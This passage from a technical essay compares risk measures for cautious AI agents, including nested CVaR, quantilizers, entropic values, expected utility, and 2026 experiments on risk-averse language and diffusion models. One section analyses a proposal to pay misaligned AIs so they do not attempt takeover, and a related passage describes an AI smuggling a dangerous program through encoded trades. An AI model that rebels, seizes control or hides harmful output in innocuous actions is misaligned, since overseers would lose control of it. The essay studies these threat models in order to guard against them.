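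V_t(X) = V_t(V_{t+1}(X)).

Applying this repeatedly breaks V into one-step measures. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) states the same for all risk measures of this kind.

The table applies three measures to the two coins.

| Measure | Before the tosses: X, Y | After heads: X, Y | After tails: X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% CVaR | 10, 1 | 0, 1 | 20, 21 |
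| Nested 50% CVaR | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 20, 21 |
| Entropic value, θ = 0.05 | 12.9, 8.6 | 7.6, 1 | 20, 21 |

The nested agent prefers Y throughout, but it values X at 0, the worst possible outcome, even though X has a mean of 15. Its adversary can double an outcome's probability at each toss, so two tosses are enough to make an outcome with probability ¼ certain. More tosses increase the adversary's power. If ten fair coins each pay 0 or 1, the total has a mean of 5 and a 50% CVaR of about 3.8, but a nested value of 0.

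The difference becomes very large if the agent chooses between Safe and Risky a thousand times, in independent rounds whose payoffs add up.

| Measure | One round of Risky (Safe: 10) | 1,000 rounds of Risky (Safe: 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% CVaR of the total | −40 | about 12,500 |
| Nested 10% CVaR | −40 | −40,000 |
| Entropic value, θ = 0.05 | about −41 | about −41,000 |

The chance that a thousand rounds of Risky bring in less than 10,000 is about four in a million, yet the nested and entropic agents both refuse every round. Any time-consistent, cash-additive agent that values every round alike must refuse them all if it would refuse a single round. It refuses the last round. In the round before, the value of the last round is a constant, which cash additivity lets the agent ignore, so it refuses again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

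An agent using the ordinary 10% CVaR accepts the thousand rounds but doesn't keep to that plan if it recalculates as it goes. Comparing Risky with Safe for all the remaining rounds, it abandons Risky with roughly 150 rounds left, whatever has happened up to then. Neither behaviour is quite right as a model of caution, and which is better depends on whether a disaster only reduces a running total or ends the run.

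A designer can weaken the caution at each step to stop it from compounding. The cap in each round has to be about 1.0023 to keep the adversary's total density ratio at 10 over a thousand rounds. The agent then values each round of Risky at 13.99, against a mean of 14, so it is hardly cautious. Haskell and colleagues also report complaints that nested measures can be overly conservative, and that people find them hard to interpret or justify because nobody thinks about risk as a CVaR of a CVaR. Nesting isn't always stricter, though. The payoff from Artzner and colleagues that has a 1% CVaR of 0.625 has a nested value of 1.

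A nested risk measure can also be used as a constraint instead of an objective. In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, Chow and Pavone (2015) minimise an expected cost while capping a nested risk. One of their motivating examples is a planetary rover that should drive as little as possible without too great a risk of mission failure. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a new cap for every state that might come next. The immediate risk cost plus the one-step risk of the new caps must stay within the current cap.

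### Rectangular sets

Some coherent measures are already time-consistent, and whether one is depends on its envelope. Distributions in the envelope can be combined by using one for the first step and, for each result of that step, any one for what follows. Economists call the envelope rectangular if it contains every such combination. Artzner and colleagues call this property "stability by pasting" and state that it holds exactly when a single worst case over the whole envelope gives the same value as working backwards one step at a time.

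The CVaR envelope fails the test. At the 50% level, it contains one distribution under which the first coin always lands heads and the second is fair, and another under which the first coin is fair and X always pays 0 after heads. Pasting the first step of the first distribution to the second step of the second makes a payoff of 0 certain. This pasted distribution has a density ratio of 4, twice the cap, so the envelope excludes it. The smallest rectangular set that contains the envelope includes every distribution over the four results, so its worst-case expected payoff is the lowest possible payoff.

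Rectangular sets arise more naturally when uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Pessimistic value iteration, the offline method that subtracts a penalty from value estimates where data is thin, allows for a separate error at every state, action and step. Its set is therefore rectangular, and its plan for a given dataset is time-consistent.

A rectangular set can't represent links between steps. Suppose a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that two tosses match wins with probability at least 0.5. Making the set rectangular by pasting lets the chance of heads change to 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, which lowers the worst case to 0.4. The agent also stops learning, because nothing connects the next toss to the earlier ones. Even after a thousand tosses, the pasted set still allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 on the next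 one. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this loss by keeping the original set.

### What law invariance leaves

The entropic agent in the coin table is consistent without any pasting or change of measure. Its value satisfies exp(−θV_{t+1}(X)) = E[exp(−θX) | what it knows at t + 1]. Averaging this expectation over what the agent might learn between t and t + 1 gives the expectation at t, so calculating the value step by step gives the same result as calculating it all at once.

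Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that only entropic values meet all five of these conditions: V is monotone, cash-additive and time-consistent; its value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final payoff; and it is negative for any payoff that might lose something and can't gain. The entropic value has a parameter θ above −∞, and it equals the expected payoff at θ = 0 and the worst possible payoff at θ = ∞. It is convex in the sense used here only if θ ≥ 0, and coherent only at θ = 0 or θ = ∞. A coherent measure of this type must therefore either ignore risk or consider only the worst outcome.

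The proof approximates every bounded gamble with a series of tiny ones. Let η be the sure payment that makes the agent just willing to accept a fair toss for plus or minus ε. By time consistency, the agent is also indifferent to a series of such tosses, each with its payment, under any rule for stopping within a fixed number of tosses. With a small enough ε and the right stopping rule, the distribution of the total comes as close as desired to any given bounded distribution. Since V depends only on the distribution, the agent's attitude to tiny tosses determines its attitude to every bounded gamble. For the entropic value, η is about θε²/2, so only θ remains to be chosen.

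Their original proof used an infinite number of steps, which left open whether the result also applied to agents with short tasks. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (July 2026) proved that two steps are enough. They also identified ordinary law invariance as the assumption responsible. It requires V to give two payoffs the same value whenever they have the same distribution, even if the agent learns the result of one early and the other late.

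Adapted law invariance is weaker than ordinary law invariance because it requires two payoffs with the same distribution to have equal values only if they also reveal information in the same way over time. Under this condition and a mild continuity requirement, the time-consistent measures are exactly the nested ones whose one-step measures are law-invariant. If the overall measure is coherent, each one-step measure has Kusuoka's form, a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014) had already reached a similar structure in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems*. They required the agent to prefer one plan to another today if, given the history so far, its distribution of values tomorrow is better.

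Adapted law invariance permits nested CVaR, but the agent then cares about timing for its own sake. A single draw that pays 0 with probability ¼ and 20 otherwise has a 50% CVaR of 10. X has the same distribution but depends on two tosses, and its nested value is 0. The agent would give up almost 10 to have the gamble settled at once, even though it can do nothing with the information. A bank that may need to raise money halfway through has a reason to care about timing. But a robot's step length is often chosen for engineering convenience, and checking the sensors twice as often could make the robot far more cautious.

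An agent can avoid the theorem's restriction in other ways. An agent that is unsure of the odds has no reason to be law-invariant, so a rectangular set of probability distributions can give it a coherent and consistent value between the two extremes. The entropic agent can use a different θ in different states, as Fan and Ruszczyński note, and remain consistent if it evaluates risk one step at a time, so a designer could raise θ near known hazards. Kupper and Schachermayer's other main theorem drops cash additivity and, under some continuity conditions, allows only the certainty equivalents of expected utility.

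### Quantilizing again and again

Repeating the cap at every step makes a CVaR agent too timid because it strengthens the adversary, but it makes a quantilizer too bold because the agent itself uses what the cap allows.

Taylor illustrates this with two independent games. In each, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy γ is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately at q = 1/8, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1, and each such pair is 64 times as likely as under γ. If it quantilizes the games jointly at q = 1/8, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and each is 8 times as likely as under γ. If all the hidden cost lies where both numbers are above 0.875, the expected cost is 64 times the base policy's when the agent quantilizes separately and 8 times when it quantilizes jointly. Quantilizing separately also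 earns more on the proxy, an average of 1.875 against about 1.67.

The joint quantilizer has to track how much of its allowance it has used. If it names 0.9 in the first game, that choice has a density ratio of 3.2. This leaves 2.5 for the second game, so it draws from the top 40% of numbers there. An agent that didn't track its use and quantilized afresh would draw from the top eighth, and the combined ratio would be 25.6. The remaining allowance plays the same role as the remaining risk level in CVaR.

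Over T steps, separate quantilizing allows a density ratio of up to (1/q)^T. The table shows a thousand independent games of this kind.

| What the agent quantilizes | Largest density ratio over the run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it imitates γ) | 1 | 500 |
| Each game, q = 0.9954 | 100 | 502 |
| The whole run, q = 0.01 | 100 | 524 |
| Each game, q = 0.01 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 995 |

The agent that quantilizes the whole run makes the best use of a limited allowance, but it still earns less than 5% more than an imitator. The agent that quantilizes each game at q = 0.01 earns nearly the maximum, but Taylor's guarantee for its whole run is too weak to be useful.

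The guarantee is much better if the hidden cost of the run is the sum of separate costs for each game. A cap of 1/q in each game then limits the expected total cost to 1/q times the base policy's, however many games there are. Taylor's stock-trading example shows how badly this assumption can fail. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share, and under the base policy each choice has probability ½. Another computer records the choices as bits and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. Suppose the AI's trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is only twice as likely as under the base policy, so if costs were additive, the expected cost would be at most twice the base policy's. But the harm comes from the whole sequence, which is about 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

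Quantilizing each trade separately would not by itself produce such a sequence, because it ranks each trade individually. But the example shows that limiting each step doesn't rule the sequence out. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption about costs than additivity could permit step-by-step quantilizing and still exclude the encoded program.

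## Is expected utility with diminishing returns a better basis?

The main alternative to a risk measure is expected utility, which is older and simpler. The agent uses a single probability distribution and maximises E[u(X)], where the utility function u is concave, meaning that it rises with the payoff but more and more slowly. Losing 100 then lowers utility more than winning 100 raises it, so the agent turns down an even bet at those stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

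### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make the case for one concave function in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They are concerned with AIs that end up with goals their developers never intended. Such an AI may try to seize control because it has nothing to lose. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work. But if it values resources in proportion to their quantity and thinks a rebellion would succeed half the time, it will want more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to value resources by

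u(w) = 1 − exp(−θw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and θ is its risk aversion (they write α). Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich it already is.

If θ = 0.01 and a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of at most 0.5, whatever the prize, because utility never exceeds 1. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, equivalent to about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would need an offer of about 98% of the universe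 to cooperate.

In general, the payment has to exceed (1/θ) ln(p/(p − s)), where p is the AI's probability of being paid and s is its probability of a successful rebellion. With s at 50%, the minimum is $81 if p is 90% and about $850 if p is 50.01%. If p is no higher than s, no modest payment is enough, so the scheme can't restrain an AI that is almost sure of winning. Forethought accepts this and hopes for deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which developers could pay to reveal their misalignment or to do safety research.

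The value of θ can vary widely. An AI with a θ of one in a million is nearly risk-neutral for bets of $1,000, but would still cooperate for about $3.9 million. However, θ can be too high. Above about 0.07, the AI would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take the 51% chance of $394.

Forethought gives four reasons to prefer this function to other kinds of risk aversion.

- It has an upper limit, so a big enough prize can't outweigh a credible salary. Logarithmic utility has no limit. With u(w) = ln(1 + w), the same beliefs and a prize of 10¹⁵ dollars, the AI would want about half the prize.
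- Wealth doesn't make the AI bolder. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100 would pay about $13 to avoid an even bet of $50, but with $1,000 it would pay only about $1.25.
- Trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.
- A sophisticated AI has no obvious reason to abandon these preferences on reflection, because they escape the usual arguments that risk aversion is irrational.

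In one scheme, developers could train the AI with real payments, paying it for each reward so that the utility of its wealth rises in proportion to the reward. For a single reward r between 0 and 1, starting from no wealth, the payment is (1/θ) ln(1/(1 − βr)), where β is a scale factor below 1. With β = 0.9 and θ = 0.01, a reward of 0.5 earns about $60 and a reward of 1 about $230. Ordinary training, which maximises expected reward, then also trains the AI to maximise the expected utility of its money. Rewards must take at least three values to teach the AI an attitude to risk, because with only two, it would favour raising the chance of the higher one whatever its attitude.

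The payment formula makes the agent risk-averse about its own money but exactly risk-neutral about task reward. If the payoffs of Safe and Risky were task rewards, it would still take Risky. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus encourages nearly risk-neutral trades with the fund's money. They want a failsafe for agents whose goals turn out wrong, which is a different project from making an agent with the right goals careful with its task.

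The failsafe also depends on whether risk aversion learned on small bets extends to the largest one, because nobody can safely train or test an AI on a real opportunity to take over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones, and Forethought reports that it did so substantially, though imperfectly.

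### The same number as the entropic value

The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure payoff c that the agent considers exactly as good. For an agent that already has wealth w and uses Forethought's function,

1 − exp(−θ(w + c)) = 1 − E[exp(−θ(w + X))].

The 1s and the common factor exp(−θw) cancel. Taking logarithms gives

c = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)],

which is the entropic value. Since u always rises with wealth, the option with the highest expected utility also has the highest entropic value. The proposed AI therefore maximises the cautious value of a convex risk measure, and its behaviour has a dual representation. At θ = 0.01, a 50% chance of boundless wealth is worth 100 × ln 2, or about $69 for certain. The adversary in the dual representation makes failure certain, and the $69 is the KL penalty for doing so.

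Most other concave utility functions don't lead to convex risk measures. The reluctance of an agent with logarithmic utility to bet changes with its wealth, so its certainty equivalent isn't cash-additive. Among expected-utility agents, only those with constant absolute risk aversion, including risk-neutral ones, judge bets the same way whatever their wealth.

Forethought also says that no other kind of risk aversion ignores background risk, meaning independent gambles that the agent faces whatever it chooses. That is true only within expected utility theory. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) studied law-invariant values that never fall when the payoff improves and that add up over independent payoffs. They proved that every such value is a weighted average of entropic values with different, possibly negative, θ. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026)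 extends the result to payoffs with several dimensions.

For example, an equal average of the entropic values at θ = 0.001 and θ = 0.1 does not depend on wealth or background risk. Under this average, a 50% chance of any fortune is worth no more than $350, and trainers could reward it as easily as Forethought's function. Of Forethought's four reasons, only reflective stability could support using a single θ instead of this average. Whether it does depends on whether an agent should satisfy the independence axiom, which the average violates.

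CVaR isn't an average of entropic values, and this can hurt agents that decide separately. Suppose each of two agents can choose plan A, which yields 10 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise, or plan B, which yields 14 with probability 80% and 6 otherwise. The 20% CVaR is 7.5 for A and 6 for B, so both agents choose A. The table shows their total payoff, assuming independent outcomes.

| Chance that the total is | Both choose A | Both choose B |
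|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 9.75% | 0% |
| Below 20 | 9.75% | 4% |
| Above 20 | 0% | 64% |

The pair of Bs is at least as likely to reach any given total, and often more likely. Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, separate decision-makers can rule out such results only if they all maximise the same weighted average of entropic values. The alternative is to coordinate their choices, which large teams of AI agents may or may not be able to do.

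### Money pumps and unwelcome information

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity that it prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Under independence, which Ellsberg's choices violate, mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.

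CVaR violates independence too, and so do worst cases over sets of distributions in general. Critics say that agents using these measures can be led into losses they could have avoided.

The earlier example of a project that depends on a coin toss shows how. An agent that uses the 70% CVaR prefers Risky to Safe by 1.43. But if a fair coin toss first determines whether the project goes ahead or ends with a loss of 1,000, the agent prefers Safe by 1.43 before the toss. Suppose the agent starts with a contract for Risky.

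1. Before the toss, a trader offers to exchange the contract for Safe at a price of 1. The agent accepts.
2. If the coin lands tails, the project ends, and the agent has paid 1 for nothing.
3. If it lands heads, the trader offers to exchange Safe for Risky at a price of 1. The agent accepts again.

The agent is now 1 or 2 poorer than if it had refused every trade. Philosophers call this a money pump.

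The same agent will also turn down free information. Suppose there is no trader, and the agent can choose between Safe and Risky either before the toss or after seeing the result. If it chooses beforehand, it picks Safe, for a value of −711.4. If it waits, it will pick Risky after heads, and that plan is worth −712.9 when evaluated before the toss. It would therefore give up as much as 1.43 to choose before seeing the result. An expected-utility agent never does this, because it ranks the options after heads the same way before and after the toss. Avoiding information is a drawback in a system that people expect to run checks before it acts.

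Gustafsson (2022) uses cases of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend the axioms of expected utility, and finds them compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence but less so for continuity.

One reply is that only a short-sighted agent can be exploited this way. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post about circular preferences, points out that an agent could look at the whole decision tree before it trades. In the coin example, such an agent would foresee buying Risky back after heads and would refuse the first exchange. It would save its money but still end up with Risky, the plan it likes less before the toss. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson describes the usual defence of independence as the argument that an agent that violates it must, in some sequence of choices,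 act against its own preference.

Resolute choice is a stronger reply. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It takes Safe after heads, so the trader earns nothing from the second exchange, and it can look at the coin without harm. Gustafsson's book has a chapter against resolute choice.

A CVaR agent can stay resolute by remembering its original target c. This works because the agent becomes an expected-utility maximiser once it has chosen c. It then maximises the expectation of min(X − c, 0), a concave utility function with a kink at c.

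A defender can also doubt that anyone would build a money pump, since the trader has to know the agent's risk level and time the offers correctly to gain at most 1.43 per exchange. This is more reassuring for a single human investor than for a language model that runs as many identical copies, because an attacker can probe one copy for weaknesses and exploit them in the rest. The defense also doesn't address the agent's aversion to information, which arises without a trader.

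### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Some philosophers think the mistake is independence. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic example. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so preferring the safer option in the first and the riskier one in the second violates independence.

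Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows it. If the possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, …, uₙ, the value of an option is

u₁ + Σ (u_j − u_{j−1}) × r(probability of getting at least u_j), summed from j = 2 to n.

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. A cautious agent has a convex r, which weights uncertain improvements by less than their probability. With r(p) = p³ and utility equal to money in millions, the agent makes the choices that Allais described. It values the first gamble at about 0.97, less than the certain million, and the 10% chance of five million at 0.005, more than the 0.0013 for an 11% chance of one million.

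When utility is linear and r is continuous and convex, this is a spectral risk measure, with φ(t) = 1 − r(1 − t). The function r(p) = p², which Buchak considers reasonable, gives φ(t) = 2t − t². This is the earlier measure, the expected value of the lower of two independent draws, and Risky's value under it is 8.3. For CVaR at level α, r is zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

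Philosophers and finance researchers therefore arrived at much the same formula. Buchak's theory is broader in that it can combine r with a concave utility function, though the value is then generally no longer cash-additive. It also attributes the weights to r, an attitude to risk separate from the agent's beliefs, rather than to the dual representation's imagined adversary who changes the odds. The agent still violates independence unless r(p) = p.

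### When the gambles repeat

Many forms of risk aversion fade when choices repeat. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* illustrates this with two options, one that yields 1 for certain and one that yields 101 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. An agent with logarithmic utility, ln(1 + x), takes the certain 1 if it chooses only once. Over 10,000 independent choices, always gambling has an expected utility of about 9.22, against 9.21 for always playing safe, so a resolute agent gambles every time. This happens because gambling's advantage in the mean grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread of the total grows only as its square root.

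Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this argument against Buchak and concludes that risk-weighted utility offers no real alternative to the standard theory. The argument also applies to spectral measures. An agent with r(p) = p² refuses one round of Risky but accepts ten, and an agent that uses the 10% CVaR accepts once there are roughly 150 rounds.

The long run can require very many repetitions, though. An agent with r(p) = p² would start to prefer the 1% gamble at around 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson gives the figure as 11, which is wrong because, by that rule, eleven gambles are worth about 1.1 and eleven safe choices are worth 11.

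The argument does not apply to agents with constant absolute risk aversion. Entropic values add over independent payoffs, so n independent, identical gambles are worth n times as much as one. An agent that refuses one such gamble therefore refuses any number of them together. Forethought adds that this also holds across copies of the AI. Copies with another kind of risk aversion might all agree to gamble because each prefers a world in which all of them do, but copies with constant absolute risk aversion have no such reason.

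An agent can keep preferring Safe to Risky over any number of rounds without having exactly constant absolute risk aversion. Wilkinson states a theorem that rules this out for any utility function whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, but the theorem is too broad. The function −exp(−0.01w) − exp(−0.02w) is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion falls from 0.02 towards 0.01 as wealth grows, yet the agent always prefers Safe because Safe has the higher expected value on both exponential terms. When the alternative to a gamble is a sure amount, the agent will refuse any number of rounds if its risk aversion never drops below a level that would make it refuse one. This helps Forethought's proposal, since training can only roughly approximate the intended function.

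Whether the escape is desirable depends on the purpose. It makes the failsafe more stable, but a careful agent that refuses a thousand rounds of Risky gives up a lot for little protection. The long-run argument is also weak for the disasters that matter most. Wilkinson points out that, for any fixed number of later choices, the stakes of a decision can be high enough that a risk-averse agent would choose differently from one that maximizes expected value. The long-run argument also assumes that payoffs keep adding up, which they don't if a crash ends the run.

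### Unknown odds and a mistaken objective

An expected-utility agent assigns one probability to each outcome, however little evidence supports it. At θ = 0.005, an agent that estimates a 5% chance of disaster values Risky at about 11.9, whether the estimate comes from 40 trials or 40,000. It can't value an option less because the option is poorly understood, and it can't make the pattern of choices Ellsberg described, which favors known odds over unknown ones.

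Rockafellar describes a repair, which is to take the worst expected utility over a set of distributions 𝒫. For Forethought's utility function, this gives

V(X) = min over P in 𝒫 of { −(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(−θX)] },

which is again the cautious value of a convex risk measure. If the set is the earlier 95% confidence interval for the chance of disaster, Risky is worth about −6 after forty trials and 11.6 after 40,000, when the agent prefers it to Safe. This agent dislikes both bad luck and ignorance, but it has given up independence to do so.

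No choice of utility function u corrects a mistaken objective, because any increasing u ranks guaranteed payoffs in the same order. Among the thousand actions whose proxy scores were certain, an agent with concave utility picks the top-scoring one, with its hidden harm of 1,000, just as a risk-neutral agent does. An upper limit on utility helps only with gambles, where it stops a small chance of an enormous, mistaken score from dominating the choice. Forethought's failsafe doesn't correct the AI's goal either. It makes the AI willing to accept a small payment instead of rebelling, and it works only while the AI thinks humans are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed.

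## What does this caution cost, and when does it backfire?

A cautious rule relies on estimates of bad outcomes, which are hard to make when those outcomes are rare and there is little data on them. After 10,000 trials of a plan, an agent that uses the 1% CVaR bases its estimate on the worst 100. Even if payoffs follow a normal distribution, the agent needs about 21 times as many trials to estimate the 1% CVaR as precisely as the mean.

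Rare disasters make this much worse. Suppose a plan yields 20 except in one run in 10,000, when it loses 1,000. Its true mean is 19.9 and its true 1% CVaR is 9.8.

| Disasters in 10,000 trials | Chance of such a record | Estimated mean | Estimated 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 20.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 37% | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 18% | 19.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 19.7 or less | −10.6 or less |

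An agent that knew the odds would narrowly prefer Safe, which is worth 10. But more than a third of agents that rely on 10,000 trials will see no disaster and take the plan. A record with no disasters is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a 3 in 10,000 chance of disaster, which would make the plan's 1% CVaR about −10.6. If the agent doesn't know how large the loss could be, the record sets no lower limit on the CVaR.

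In a simulator, designers can produce bad runs on purpose. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) uses the cross-entropy method to find the conditions that lead to the worst outcomes and sample them more often. Designers then have to reweight the results to match the true frequencies. If disasters came up in one run in ten instead of one in 10,000, each would get a weight of one thousandth. This works only if the simulator contains the disaster and the designers know how common it really is.

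### Learning only from failure

A common way to train an agent on CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α of them, and adjust the policy to do better in those. Early in training, most episodes are failures. Suppose an agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and reaches it by luck in 5% of episodes. At α = 10%, the episodes kept are all failures, so training discards every example of how to succeed. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

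More data wouldn't help here, because the objective, the 10% CVaR, stays at 0 until the success rate passes 90%. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% therefore doesn't improve it. Over the same range, the entropic value at θ = 0.05 rises only from about 1 to about 14, while the mean rises from 5 to 50.

The remedy is to start training at a level of 1, which gives the plain mean, and lower the level gradually to α. In the example, the CVaR at level α′ begins to respond to the success rate once that rate exceeds 1 − α′, so the agent keeps learning as long as its success rate stays above 1 − α′ while α′ falls. Greenberg and colleagues describe their schedule as heuristic, and lowering the level too fast would presumably leave the agent stuck again. The schedule also makes the agent's objective nearly risk-neutral when the agent is least competent, which is harmless in a simulator but could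 do damage on real equipment.

### Caution in current generative models

Experiments from 2026 apply risk measures to language and image models. In most of them, the reported loss in average performance from caution was small or zero, but some of these results are less reassuring than they look.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models to maximise the CVaR of a reward model's score, less the usual KL penalty, over the possible responses to each prompt. Their main tests use Pythia-70M, a very small model, on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, writing positive film reviews and avoiding toxic text. For comparison, they also train separate models at single risk levels with an earlier method. The table compares a nearly risk-neutral model, trained at α = 0.9, with a cautious one, trained at α = 0.1. Each figure is the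 average score of the worst 20% or the worst 80% of responses, and higher is better.

| Task | Worst 20%, α = 0.9 | Worst 20%, α = 0.1 | Worst 80%, α = 0.9 | Worst 80%, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Film reviews | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | −0.292 | −0.105 | −0.094 | −0.086 |

The cautious model has a much better tail on all three tasks. Only the film reviews show a drawback, a drop from 0.89 to 0.79, and that drop may not be real. For the α = 0.9 model, Liu and colleagues also report an average of 0.69 over the worst 60% of reviews. No review can score above 1, so the worst 80% can average at most 0.77, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

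On harmlessness, by contrast, the scores may miss a drawback of caution, because they leave out the best fifth of responses and so aren't overall averages. The published figures imply that responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles averaged about 12.3 for the α = 0.9 model and 9.4 for the more cautious α = 0.1 model. Caution seems to have lowered the scores of good responses. How much this matters is debatable, since an already harmless answer may gain little from a higher score.

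Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can change the level of caution without retraining. It has about 1% more parameters than the original. At levels it hadn't seen in training, it came close to models trained separately for each level, scoring 8.54 for harmlessness on the worst 20%, against their 8.58. An untrained model with the risk level stated in its prompt scored 0.98.

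Caution is likely to reduce the average reward only slightly in tests like these, because the reward model gives each response a fixed score and the only randomness is in which response the model samples. A model that always gave its highest-scoring response would have the best possible mean and CVaR at every level. A trade-off between the two arises only because the KL penalty keeps the model's responses varied.

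The same is true in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026). A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Liang and Yu's method leaves the model unchanged but steers those steps towards a better CVaR, and they compare it with a version that steers towards a better mean. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make images of a cat. In the table, scores are payoffs, and the tail is the worst 20% of outputs.

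| Test | Mean, risk-neutral | Mean, cautious | Tail, risk-neutral | Tail, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | −0.71 | −0.59 | −1.34 | −1.02 |
| Images that compress well | −73.0 | −67.1 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
| Images with a high aesthetic score | 5.917 | 5.929 | 5.515 | 5.534 |

Caution improved the mean as well as the tail in all three tests, though only slightly for aesthetics. Liang and Yu say that the CVaR objective doesn't guarantee a better mean. Part of the improvement may come from giving cost more weight relative to the KL penalty. In the synthetic test, the cautious objective multiplies any cost beyond the threshold by five, but both methods use the same KL penalty. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral method with a weaker penalty. Liang and Yu varied the penalty on the synthetic data and report that the cautious method still gave a better tail for a given likelihood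 under the original model.

The number of samples proven to be enough to find the CVaR threshold grows as one over the fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that number by sixteen. The proof assumes that costs are bounded.

In *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the risk comes from people who disagree about what a good answer is. The baseline generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest average score. The cautious rule calculates each response's entropic value over the individual scores, then returns the response with the least disagreement among those whose value is close to the best. Separate raters' average rating rose from 7.56 with the baseline to 8.08 with the cautious rule, and the average over the worst tenth of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was largest where people disagreed most. The cautious rule won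 51 comparisons and lost 4 in the most disputed fifth of prompts, while it won 11 and lost 9 in the least disputed fifth.

The optimiser's curse is a likely explanation for why a cautious rule got a better average than a rule that maximises the average. Some responses have high averages only by luck, and a penalty on disagreement helps to filter them out.

In tests by Zou and colleagues using automated scoring, the cautious rule lowered average reward slightly, by 0.07 to 0.14 points from baselines between 3.3 and 4.5, across two language models and two sets of prompts. The scores also became 16% to 25% less sensitive to rewording of the response. That sensitivity is a stand-in for human disagreement, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.65.

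No action's result in these tests depended on luck in the outside world. An agent choosing between Safe and Risky can't improve both its mean and its tail at once, and it gives up 4 points on average each time it chooses Safe.

### When every option has a terrible worst case

A rule based only on bad outcomes may be unable to rank options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Suppose two plans each lose 100 in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, one yields 20 and the other 5. Both have a 10% CVaR of −100, although their means are 8 and −5.5. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest mean.

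That only settles exact ties. If the second plan lost 99.99 instead of 100, its CVaR would be higher and the agent would choose it, giving up about 13.5 points on average to save a hundredth of a point in the tail. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR, which is still a coherent measure, avoids this. In the example, a weight of one in a thousand on the mean is enough to make the agent choose the first plan.

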